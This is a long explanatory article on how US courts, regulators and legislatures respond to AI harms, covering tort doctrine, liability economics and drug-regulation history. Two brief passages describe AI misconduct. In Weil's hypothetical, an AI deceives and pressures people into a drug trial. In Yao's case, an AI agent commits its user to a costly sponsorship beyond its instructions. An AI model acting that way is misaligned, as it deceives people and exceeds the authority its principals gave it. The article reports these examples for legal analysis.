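# How courts and legislatures respond to evidence of harm from AI

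## How a harm becomes a lawsuit or a law

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone in the United States, the law can respond in four ways. The injured person can sue the companies behind the system, a state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, a regulatory agency can use its existing powers, or a legislature can pass a new statute. The private lawsuit needs the least preparation because it rests on tort law, which lets people injured by a civil wrong ask a court for money or an order to stop the conduct. Judges developed most of tort law by deciding earlier cases, and it applies to new technologies as soon as they appear. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls existing regulation of the most general AI models "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main way of governing these models until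 legislators pass stronger laws.

In an invented case, Ruth, who lives in California, has a new prescription for arthritis tablets taken once a week. She asks the chatbot in a health app how often to take them, and it answers once a day. Ten days later she is in hospital with permanent kidney damage. The company that runs the app is the deployer, the term for a company or agency that puts an AI system to use. It pays a larger company, the developer, for the model the chatbot runs on. Researchers who count such events would call this an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use harmed someone or nearly did.

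### From complaint to appeal

Ruth's lawyer starts by filing a complaint. The lawyer uses it to describe Ruth's injury, explain how she believes the companies caused it and ask for a remedy, according to *Civil Cases* on U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. She can file in federal court because the companies are from another state and she claims more than $75,000, but the federal judge will still apply California's tort law. Nobody has tested her allegations at this point, so a news report of a new lawsuit describes one side's account.

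The companies can answer the complaint point by point or first file a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The motion asks the judge to end the case before anyone gathers evidence. A guide for journalists from U.S. Courts lists the usual grounds: the court has no authority over the case, the plaintiff failed to deliver the papers properly, she cannot show an injury of her own connected to the dispute, or her complaint describes nothing the law treats as a wrong. To rule on the last ground, the judge assumes that the facts Ruth alleges are true and decides whether the law would then give her a remedy. Denying the motion means only that Ruth's claim is legally possible. The judge has not found that the chatbot gave the answer, that the answer damaged her kidneys or that anyone was careless. Nor does a dismissal mean the judge found that the injury never happened.

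The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, quote a 2020 appeals court decision that distinguishes alleging causation from proving it. The plaintiff in that case would eventually have to prove that a manufacturer's failure to report problems to the federal drug regulator led to her injuries, but at the complaint stage she only had to allege a causal connection.

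Discovery follows the motion, and each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Ruth's lawyer would ask for the chat log, the developer's tests on dosage questions, complaints from other users and staff messages about them. The law firm K&L Gates expects testing records, monitoring signals and the history of changes to a system to be central in such cases (*AI Product Liability*, 2026). Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, by arguing that no factual dispute needs a jury and that the law clearly favours its case.

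The "overwhelming majority" of cases end before trial, according to U.S. Courts, through a judge's order or a settlement. Settlement terms often stay private, so if Ruth settles, outsiders may never learn what the companies paid, and no jury will decide whether the chatbot was defective. When many people have similar injuries, courts can put their lawsuits before one judge in a coordinated proceeding, called multidistrict litigation (MDL) in federal court and a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) in California state court. That judge may hold bellwether trials, which are early trials of a few typical cases, and lawyers use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth.

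If Ruth goes to trial in federal court, a jury of six to twelve people decides whether the companies are responsible and then how much they owe. Its verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. Ruth wins if the jury finds her account more likely than not to be true, a far lower standard than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal law. The loser can appeal, and the appeals court reviews the written record of the trial, mainly for legal errors. The verdict binds only Ruth and the companies, but an appeals court's ruling on a point of law guides judges in later cases, so it can matter more to the next plaintiff than the size of Ruth's award.

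### What the injured person must prove

Ruth would probably bring several claims at once. One is negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonably careful person or company would take in the same situation. A company can be negligent by acting or by failing to act, according to the Judicial Council's jury instruction *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025). Ruth would argue that a careful company would have tested its chatbot on common dosage questions, or made it fetch the dose from the official label. The companies would reply that they did test and that no testing catches every error. The wrong answer alone would not prove negligence, since careful companies make mistakes too. Ramakrishnan thinks proving carelessness is too heavy a burden when a model has plainly malfunctioned, and proposes that jurors in such cases could infer it from the malfunction alone. He also notes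 that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If the chatbot had cost Ruth her savings instead of damaging her kidneys, she might have no negligence claim at all.

Under strict product liability, a seller is liable for an injury caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law by judges, lawyers and scholars, sorts defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a fault in an individual unit, such as one cracked bottle. Ruth's complaint would focus on design and warnings, because every customer uses the same software.

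A design defect is a danger built into every unit that a safer, feasible design would have avoided. California lets plaintiffs prove one in two ways, which the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) sets out:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, in a use or misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. The judge must first decide whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about such a product. Ruth would say that anyone expects a health app to know a weekly tablet from a daily one; the companies would say that people know chatbots make things up.
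- Under the risk-benefit test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. Once Ruth shows that the design caused her injury, the burden passes to the company to prove that the product is not defective.

The Restatement's test, quoted in CALI's open casebook chapter *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, is stricter on plaintiffs because they must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. For Ruth, that could be a chatbot that declines dosage questions or copies the answer from the label.

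Failure to warn is liability for not telling users about a danger that the maker knew about or should have known about. In California, the risk must have been known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the company supplied the product, and courts hold the maker to the knowledge of an expert in its field. Ordinary users must also have been unlikely to recognise the danger. If the app's small print included the line "answers can be wrong", a jury would usually decide whether that was an adequate warning about overdoses. Even if it wasn't, the company isn't liable for failure to warn if Ruth would have ignored an adequate warning.

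Ruth must prove causation on every theory. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines a cause as a "substantial factor" in the harm, which must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The companies will emphasize that Ruth's pill box had the right dose on it. If she misread the box and would have taken a tablet a day whatever the chatbot answered, her claim fails. If she trusted the chatbot over the box, a negligent company remains responsible, because under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) it cannot avoid liability by showing that another person or event also contributed. The jury may still reduce her award for her own share of the fault. Causation is harder to settle in lawsuits over suicides, because the person's own act came between the chatbot's words and the death. Benjamin Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for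 Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), expects causation to decide the negligence claims in those cases.

If Ruth wins, compensatory damages cover her hospital bills, lost wages and suffering. She could also get punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and deter others. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025), she would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not", that the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Failing to test the chatbot would rarely be enough. An email showing that a manager read reports of overdoses and chose to leave the chatbot running might be, but plaintiffs can get that kind of email only through discovery.

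### Three defences that can end a claim early

Some defences don't depend on whether the advice was bad. A judge can often rule on them at the motion to dismiss, which is why much of the early argument over AI concerns them.

The companies' lawyers may argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and so falls outside product liability. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) that many courts have historically limited product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and treated software as a service or a way of conveying ideas. Some courts have recently accepted software as a product where the developer designed it, sold it to a mass market and controlled the feature that caused the harm. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled the question, which leaves negligence as the only tort that clearly applies to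 AI developers. If this defence succeeds, Ruth loses her strict liability claims but keeps her negligence claim.

Defendants raise a broader objection, that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court awards. K&L Gates observes that plaintiffs respond by aiming their complaints at guardrails, default settings and marketing. Ruth's lawyer would write less about the sentence "once a day" and more about the missing dose check. In a 2025 case over a character chatbot, one federal trial court drew roughly this distinction between a chatbot's words and its design. The distinction is awkward in a dosing case, where the missing check matters only because it let the sentence through.

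Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. To decide whether a service is protected, many courts ask whether it "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written before any court had decided how the law treats new chatbots, illustrates the test with the website Roommates.com. A federal appeals court held that the law protected the site for what users wrote in a blank text box about the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools the site had designed to filter people by sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children.

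The companies' defence might succeed if Ruth's chatbot only displayed a line from someone else's web page, but it is weaker if the chatbot composed the answer itself. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that generated answers look "far more like authored speech". Some commentators disagree, arguing that a chatbot only recombines public data in response to a user's prompt. Even if the defence fails, Ruth still has to prove her claims.

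### Routes outside the private lawsuit

An attorney general usually sues under consumer-protection law. Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and many also forbid unfair ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the app's advertising promised answers as reliable as a pharmacist's, the attorney general could sue over that promise, generally without having to prove what damaged Ruth's kidneys.

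A regulator can act only within its existing authority, and the limits of that authority over chatbots are unclear. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, has said that generative AI products range from those outside its control to those it oversees as devices. The agency admits that this has confused users, particularly when a company has not promoted the product for medical use.

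The legislature could meanwhile require every health chatbot to check doses against the official label. A company would break that rule by releasing a chatbot without the check, even if nobody got hurt. Tort liability requires an injury, so Ruth would have no case without one. However, K&L Gates expects plaintiffs in tort cases to cite new state statutes as evidence of which risks a company should have foreseen, even where those statutes do not directly apply. Ramakrishnan thinks liability can also work against prevention by giving developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own models.

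In the future, someone in Ruth's position could sue under the new statute only if it includes a private right of action, which is permission for injured people to sue. Illinois's law on fingerprints, face scans and similar data includes one, so anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue. Where a statute has none, enforcement is left to public officials and depends on their budget and willingness to act.

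Federal law can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. The Congressional Research Service describes lawsuits against health insurers over the use of algorithms to deny claims. Two courts held that the federal Medicare statute displaced patients' state consumer-protection claims against private Medicare plans, but not other claims, such as breach of contract. Another court let similar consumer-protection claims proceed against a private insurer because the federal law on employee benefits did not displace them. Patients with similar complaints therefore had different rights depending on who insured them.

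### Response lag

The response lag is the time between the first documented harm and a given legal response to it. A single harm has several lags, because the first complaint, the first verdict and the first statute come on different dates. The end of each lag is usually easy to find because courts and legislatures date their documents, but the start is often open to dispute.

A real case similar to Ruth's shows how much the measured lag between a harm and a lawsuit can depend on the starting date. Sam Nelson, aged 19, died in May 2025 after combining Xanax, the herbal product kratom and alcohol. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 12 May 2026, alleging that the chatbot had coached him, as Insurance Journal reported in *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). OpenAI does not accept that ChatGPT was responsible, according to Android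 Authority. The lawsuit came a little under a year after his death. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public monitor of AI incidents lists the case as *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026) and gives the date of the lawsuit, so the lag calculated from that entry would be zero.

The lag could be measured from other starting dates. If the developer's own tests had shown wrong doses six months before Ruth fell ill, her lawyer would say that the lag began with the tests, although a known risk is not yet a harm. Discovery might turn up an earlier patient whose doctors never connected the overdose to a chatbot, which would move the starting date back. The lag also depends on how broadly one describes the harm. The Nelson lawsuit came less than a year after the death it concerns, but if the harm is dangerous chatbot advice in general,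 the lag also includes the time such advice had been hurting people before that death.

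## Theories of when harm brings liability and when it brings regulation

Economists and political scientists have offered reasons for the response lag, which is the time the law takes to act. Economists ask when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make companies careful, and when a regulator should set rules before anyone gets hurt. Political scientists ask what makes legislators act at all.

### How the threat of a lawsuit changes a company's choice

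The economic account goes back to *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier while a tug company was moving barges nearby. The man employed to look after the barge was ashore, and it drifted away and sank. The appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under his test, anyone who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

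Suppose the company behind Ruth's health app faces a 1% chance that its chatbot will cause $10 million of injuries in the coming year. The expected loss is the harm multiplied by its probability, or $100,000. A dose check would cost $60,000 and remove the risk, so the company is negligent under Hand's test if it leaves the check out. If every victim sued and won, the company would also expect to pay more in damages than the check costs, so it would buy the check without a regulator telling it to.

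Many patients would never sue, though. Some would blame the tablets or their own misreading of the box, and others couldn't find a lawyer or prove what the chatbot had told them. If only 30% sue and win, the company expects to pay $30,000, half the price of the check, so it skips the check. The check would pay for itself only if the company expected at least 60% of victims to sue and win.

A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/0.3. The company would then owe about $33.3 million when it lost, which would bring its expected liability back to $100,000 (1% × 30% × $33.3 million). *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of the field by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, gives the general rule that damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer will have to pay. A firm should therefore pay a multiple of the harm if it dumps toxic waste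 at night, but not if it causes harm in plain view.

Shavell and the Stanford economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in 1998 for multiplying damages to account for victims who never sue. US courts don't calculate punitive damages this way. They test for malice, oppression or fraud, regardless of how many other victims failed to sue. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil guessed that judges had not adopted the multiplier because most follow precedent, and because many people think punitive damages should express disapproval, which seems out of place when a company was merely careless. The multiplier also requires an estimate of how many victims never sued, and nobody has that number for chatbot injuries.

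Negligence gives a company a stronger incentive than strict liability to take any precaution that a court can see and judge. Suppose the dose check only cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, the company still pays for the accidents that remain, so the check saves it at most $80,000. Under negligence, a company with the check owes nothing, so the check saves it up to $100,000.

Under negligence law, a company that has installed the required safety check can release its app to ten times as many patients without paying for the injuries that remain. Shavell's term for this scale is the activity level, and only strict liability makes companies pay for it. Weil gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether she was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether she needed such a heavy car. A court hearing a negligence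 claim against an AI developer would be similarly unlikely to ask whether the company should have released the model at all.

### Shavell's four factors

In the article that most later work starts from, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, named four things that decide between lawsuits and rules made in advance:

- Who knows more about the risk. A company usually understands its own product better than an official does, which favours liability.
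- Whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do. If it couldn't, the threat of a lawsuit loses force.
- Whether the company would face a suit. Victims may not know what hurt them, or may each have lost too little to bother.
- Administrative cost. Courts spend money only after somebody gets hurt, while a regulator has to check the careful and the careless alike.

Shavell thought American practice broadly followed these factors. The law left ordinary accidents mostly to tort, and it regulated hazards to health and the environment, where victims often cannot trace their illness to a source.

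The developer of Ruth's chatbot knows far more about its model than the Food and Drug Administration does, which favors liability. But many overdoses would look to a doctor like a patient's mistake, which favors regulation. Knowledge can also favor regulation, because a regulator that collected incident reports from every health app might spot a pattern that no single company could see in its own complaints.

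Lawmakers rarely have to choose one method, as Shavell argued with some algebra in a companion paper from the same year. In the model set out by Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, each company picks the spending on care, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more on safety. The chance that victims sue is q, the harm is h, and the company's assets are y. Victims who sue can collect at most min(h, y), the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If q is less than 1 or y is less than h, the company spends too little on safety, though it still spends more as h rises, until h reaches y.

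The regulator in the model can enforce its standard on everyone but cannot tell one company's risk from another's, so it sets a single standard suited to the average risk. If one chatbot gives recipes and another gives drug doses, the recipe company has to spend too much on testing, while the dosage company can spend too little.

When regulation and liability both apply, the regulator can lower the standard, which reduces the burden on the recipe company, while fear of lawsuits leads the dosage company to do more than the standard requires. Shavell showed that this combination works best except in two extreme cases. If victims always sue and companies can always pay, liability alone is enough. If lawsuits are very unlikely or companies are very poor, no company does more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing to regulation. The result holds only if the regulator knows a precaution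 that reduces the risk, which is a strong assumption for the most advanced AI.

### Harms too large to pay for

If the health app company facing the $10 million risk has only $4 million, it cannot lose more than that. Its expected liability is then at most $40,000 even if every victim sues, so it skips the $60,000 check. If 30% sue, the figure drops to $12,000. Multiplying the damages makes no difference, because the company couldn't pay even the original $10 million. It would need at least $20 million in assets for multiplied damages to give it a reason to buy the check.

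Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell lists several remedies. One is to make a richer party liable for harm the poorer one causes, as the law does with employers and their employees. In Ruth's case, the richer party would most obviously be the developer. Another is a tax on the expected harm. If a firm with $100,000 in assets creates a 1% risk of a $1 million harm, it can afford a $10,000 tax, although it could pay for only a tenth of the harm. A third is compulsory insurance, which works when insurers can see how careful a company is and set its premium accordingly. When they cannot, insurance may make matters worse, since the company pays the same premium whether or not it takes care.

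Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof for the harms that matter most. He expects most of the harm from advanced AI to come in catastrophes so large that nobody could collect compensation. He told AXRP that he understood insurance policies to stop at around $10 billion, which would cover roughly a thousand deaths at the value of about $10 million that US regulators place on a life. He writes in Noema that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it could get.

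Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. A few hundred fall ill and sue. Their injuries would justify ordinary damages, but the failure also shows that the company released a system it could not control, which could have done something far worse. Weil would have the jury add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company risked. The award would be larger the more closely the actual harm was linked to the catastrophic risk, so that a company trying to avoid the smaller harm would also have to reduce the risk of the larger one.

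Two other parts of Weil's proposal support this one. He would have courts treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite, which brings strict liability. He would also have legislatures require developers to carry insurance that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. He sees the insurer as a check on developers who don't believe in the risk, because those developers would have to convince somebody with money at stake.

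Weil concedes most of the legal objections. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the paper, he notes that no court has based punitive damages on injuries that never happened. Courts also require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary damages. He expects judges to refuse such awards and thinks a statute is the more likely route.

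Another objection is that juries would have to put a number on a disaster that experts cannot agree about. Weil replies that individual errors matter little as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction, since companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, under which damages would increase for each item on a checklist of danger signs that the system had shown. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that it would reduce juries' discretion much.

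A more serious difficulty is that the scheme depends on near misses. Weil uses the figure of a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which is an expected 100 deaths, or $1 billion at the value regulators place on a life. If the system has an even chance of causing a smaller harm that ends in court, an award of $2 billion would make the company bear the full expected cost. If the chance is only 5%, the award would have to be $20 billion, twice the limit of the insurance policies Weil describes, and many companies would again be judgment-proof. He accepts that other policy measures would have to address any danger that gives no warning. He also worries that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without reducing the large risk.

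Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung give tort law a smaller part, filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, mainly because of Shavell's first factor. A regulator has to know which precautions work, and for the most advanced systems even the developers don't. But Shavell's second factor favors regulation, most strongly for the catastrophes Weil cares about. Who is right depends a good deal on whether anyone can yet name a safety rule that would help.

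### What makes legislators act

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three things that develop separately: a problem that officials take seriously, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and a favourable political mood. He called the short period when all three are present a policy window. Kingdon found that advocates often keep a proposal ready for years and attach it to whichever problem comes along, so the drafting of a statute's first version may matter more than any later step in its history.

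Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies focusing events, which can open these windows. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or signal greater harm to come, are concentrated on a particular place or group, and become known to the public almost as soon as officials hear of them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 fits this definition, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year after more than a decade of deadlock. Poisonings by a single medicine in 1937 had a similar effect on federal drug law. Birkland found that many disasters change little, especially when no organised group is ready to use them to press for change.

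Ruth's overdose would fail Birkland's test because it happened to one person, at home, and her doctors might never have mentioned a chatbot. Sam Nelson's death made news when his parents sued. When harm affects people one at a time, a lawsuit can draw some of the attention a disaster would, because it gives reporters a date, a named victim and a company to call.

A lawsuit can also uncover facts. In *When All Else Fails* (2007), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that companies know much more than regulators about their products' dangers and have little reason to share it. A plaintiff's lawyer has the legal power to demand the documents and a financial reason to read them. Timothy Lytton, who studied lawsuits against gun makers and against the Catholic Church over sexual abuse, argued that litigation can put a neglected problem on the agenda and change how people understand it, even when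 the plaintiffs lose. The argument is weakest when cases end early. A judge who dismisses Ruth's complaint stops her lawyer from seeing the test results, and a confidential settlement may keep them from everyone else.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes how public fear of a danger can reinforce itself. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so each new story makes it seem more common, and those with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Activists, journalists and companies can all exploit the process. A legislature caught up in such a cascade may pass a strict law on a rare harm and ignore a common one that lacks a memorable victim. This is hard to apply to AI because an early response to a real danger looks much like a cascade from outside. Telling them apart would require a count of the harms, which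 depends on people reporting them.

A speaker on a Manhattan Institute panel objected to governments using lawsuits to regulate industries. The speaker argued that voters lose their say when courts settle large public questions, and that private lawyers working for a share of the winnings gain the power of the state. The economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts sometimes make mistakes, and that companies unable to predict verdicts may abandon useful products. A safety standard could reduce that risk if following it lowered a company's liability or, in some situations, removed it.

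Polinsky and Shavell came to doubt part of the law that Ruth would rely on. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argued that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to be safe, since customers avoid dangerous brands and regulators punish unsafe makers. Most victims also have some insurance. They therefore saw only modest gains from liability for these products, and they estimated that litigation costs more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. The argument is less persuasive for chatbots. Customers can hardly compare the error rates of two health apps, and the FDA's authority over the apps is uncertain, so neither market pressure nor regulation is yet a reliable substitute for liability.

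### Whether existing law can cope with AI

The dispute is sharper in two articles from 2026. Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should mostly leave AI alone. He traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT, and points to more than 150 federal AI bills in one two-year Congress. He says that laws written for one technology date quickly and that large companies have the lobbyists to shape them. In his view, tort, contract and fraud law have neither fault because they apply to everyone and judges adjust them case by case. He accepts that the law must sometimes change, but thinks changes should be rare, modest and general.

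*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Ha-Chi Tran, 2026) argues that existing liability law is inadequate for AI. The law assumes a stable product, a cause that a victim can trace and a responsible person whom a court can reach. AI systems change after release, nobody can fully explain their outputs, and several companies in different countries may have built them. Tran's example is a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. A patient who gets bad advice might sue the local firm, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is liable. Tran looks to the shared compensation schemes that governments and industries have set up for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, but doubts that rival governments would agree on one for AI.

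Ruth's case offers some support for each theory. Fraud and carelessness are old wrongs, as Dickinson says, and Ruth needs no new statute to sue over them. But the defence that the chatbot is a service, not a product, could defeat her strict liability claims regardless of how dangerous the chatbot was. If the developer had been in another country, she might have recovered only what the app company could pay.

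Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) takes a position between them. Yao starts from the interaction log, a record of what the user asked for and what the system did at each step, which is better evidence than most accidents leave behind. In one case Yao discusses, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Judges already have rules for contractors who exceed their instructions, and Yao would apply them by finding the step at which the agent left the task. In cases like this one, the log resolves Tran's worry about tracing a harm. It is less useful for proving defective design, because it shows what the chatbot told Ruth but not whether the developer could have built a safer one, which she still needs discovery to find out.

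### Predictions that the evidence can test

These theories lead to different expectations about what courts and legislatures will do:

- If Shavell is right about the chance of suit, AI lawsuits will cluster around severe injuries that leave a clear record, such as a death with a saved conversation. Errors that cost many people a little, or that victims cannot detect, will seldom reach court however common they are.
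- If Birkland and Kingdon are right, statutes will follow soon after highly publicised harms and will copy proposals that already existed. Laws passed after long, quiet preparation with no such event would count against Birkland.
- If Wagner and Lytton are right, regulators and legislators will act on documents that lawsuits uncovered, and they will act less where cases end before discovery or settle in secret.
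- If Kuran and Sunstein are right, the subjects of new laws will follow news coverage more closely than they follow the number or severity of injuries.
- If Dickinson is right, AI cases will turn on ordinary questions of proof, such as whether the company was careless. If Tran is right, judges will dismiss well-documented claims because no existing category fits or no court can reach the defendant.

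## What drugs, cars, tobacco and guns show

Drugs, cars, cigarettes and guns have injured people for so long that most of the legal response to them is on record. The theories above can be checked against that record before anyone applies them to AI. The best-known case, a poisonous medicine in 1937, also seems to fit Birkland's account of focusing events most closely.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

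In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an account written for the Food and Drug Administration's magazine, the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and began shipping it in September. No law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people in 15 states died of kidney failure, many of them children with sore throats.

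The agency learned of the deaths on 14 October and put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. They read thousands of sales slips and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Selling a toxic drug was not a federal offence, but mislabelling one was, so the agency relied on the mislabelling offence. The word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, which this was not. If Massengill had called its product a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency could not have seized any of it.

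The victims' families could sue without a new law. They did so at once and had collected more than $150,000 by October 1938, according to a *Time* report quoted in WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. That would be about $1,400 per death. Samuel Massengill, who owned the company, said he felt no responsibility because the factory had made the product exactly as intended.

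President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight months after the first deaths. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) use this law to examine what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and the anger drives politicians to regulate. They note that scholars commonly repeat this idea. The deaths explain some parts of the Act better than others.

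*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* is a history by David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first version of the bill and admits to being a biased judge. Senator Royal Copeland introduced that version in June 1933, more than four years before anyone drank the elixir. It stuck in committee while drug makers, apple growers worried about limits on insecticide residue, and a rival agency that wanted to keep control of advertising fought over its terms. The public hardly noticed. Cavers counted one front-page story about the bill in the New York Times in five years, and it reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Yet he thought there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass, because the industries feared that defeating the bill outright would make customers stop trusting them.

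The deaths had the most effect on the section on new drugs. The 1933 draft had kept the agency to its existing role of catching violations after the event, and Cavers, looking back, thought that a licensing system would not have been politically practicable. Within weeks of the poisonings, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep any new drug off the market until the government had found it safe, and in May 1938 the Senate passed it without debate. Congress then folded a House version into the main Act. But the reformers had lost control of drug advertising to a rival agency, the Federal Trade Commission, in March 1938, while the deaths were still recent.

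Ballentine gives the deaths a larger role, as the shock that ended a stalemate. A bill was already waiting, and officials were ready to present the deaths as proof that it was needed. Both accounts are compatible on this point, which is the one that bears on AI. According to *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, the Secretary of Agriculture's report presented the poisonings as avoidable and blamed a gap in the law. That is closer to Kingdon's account, in which advocates keep a proposal ready for the next suitable problem, than to one in which public anger determines what the law says.

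### Thalidomide, a disaster that mostly happened elsewhere

Twenty-five years later Congress rewrote the Act after a drug caused injuries almost entirely in other countries. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries later recommended it for morning sickness. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company that the drug was causing severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with them.

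Thalidomide never reached pharmacies in the United States. Its American licensee applied for approval in September 1960, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports 17 American cases of birth defects from the drug, compared with more than 2,500 in Germany. The American cases occurred because the company had given out more than 2.5 million tablets while its application was pending, which embarrassed Congress. Over 1,200 doctors received the tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients in nominal clinical trials. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, an encyclopedia article from Arizona State University.

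Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill, which grew out of an investigation of the industry and was losing momentum. In July 1962 he took the thalidomide story to the press, and Congress passed the amendments on 10 October, less than eleven months after Lenz's warning. The price controls in his original bill did not survive, according to the FDA's history, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The provisions that passed only partly addressed the thalidomide disaster. New rules on clinical trials dealt directly with the way the 2.5 million tablets had been distributed, but the best-known change required companies to prove that a drug worked, and thalidomide's effectiveness as a sedative had not been at issue.

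The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Critics blamed the requirement to prove effectiveness for the fall, and for higher prices. The two averages don't show how many of the missing drugs would have been useful.

### Approval before sale and reports after it

Premarket approval means that a company may not sell a product until an agency has reviewed the evidence for it. Under the 1938 Act, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and the agency had to show harm to keep it off the market. The 1962 amendments instead required the manufacturer to prove that its drug was safe and to present substantial evidence that it worked, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

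Congress extended the idea to medical devices in 1976, this time after lawsuits. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device first sold in 1970, caused serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of women sued. According to the Supreme Court in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), many people concluded from the litigation that tort law alone could not manage dangerous devices. Thirteen states had their own device laws by the time Congress acted.

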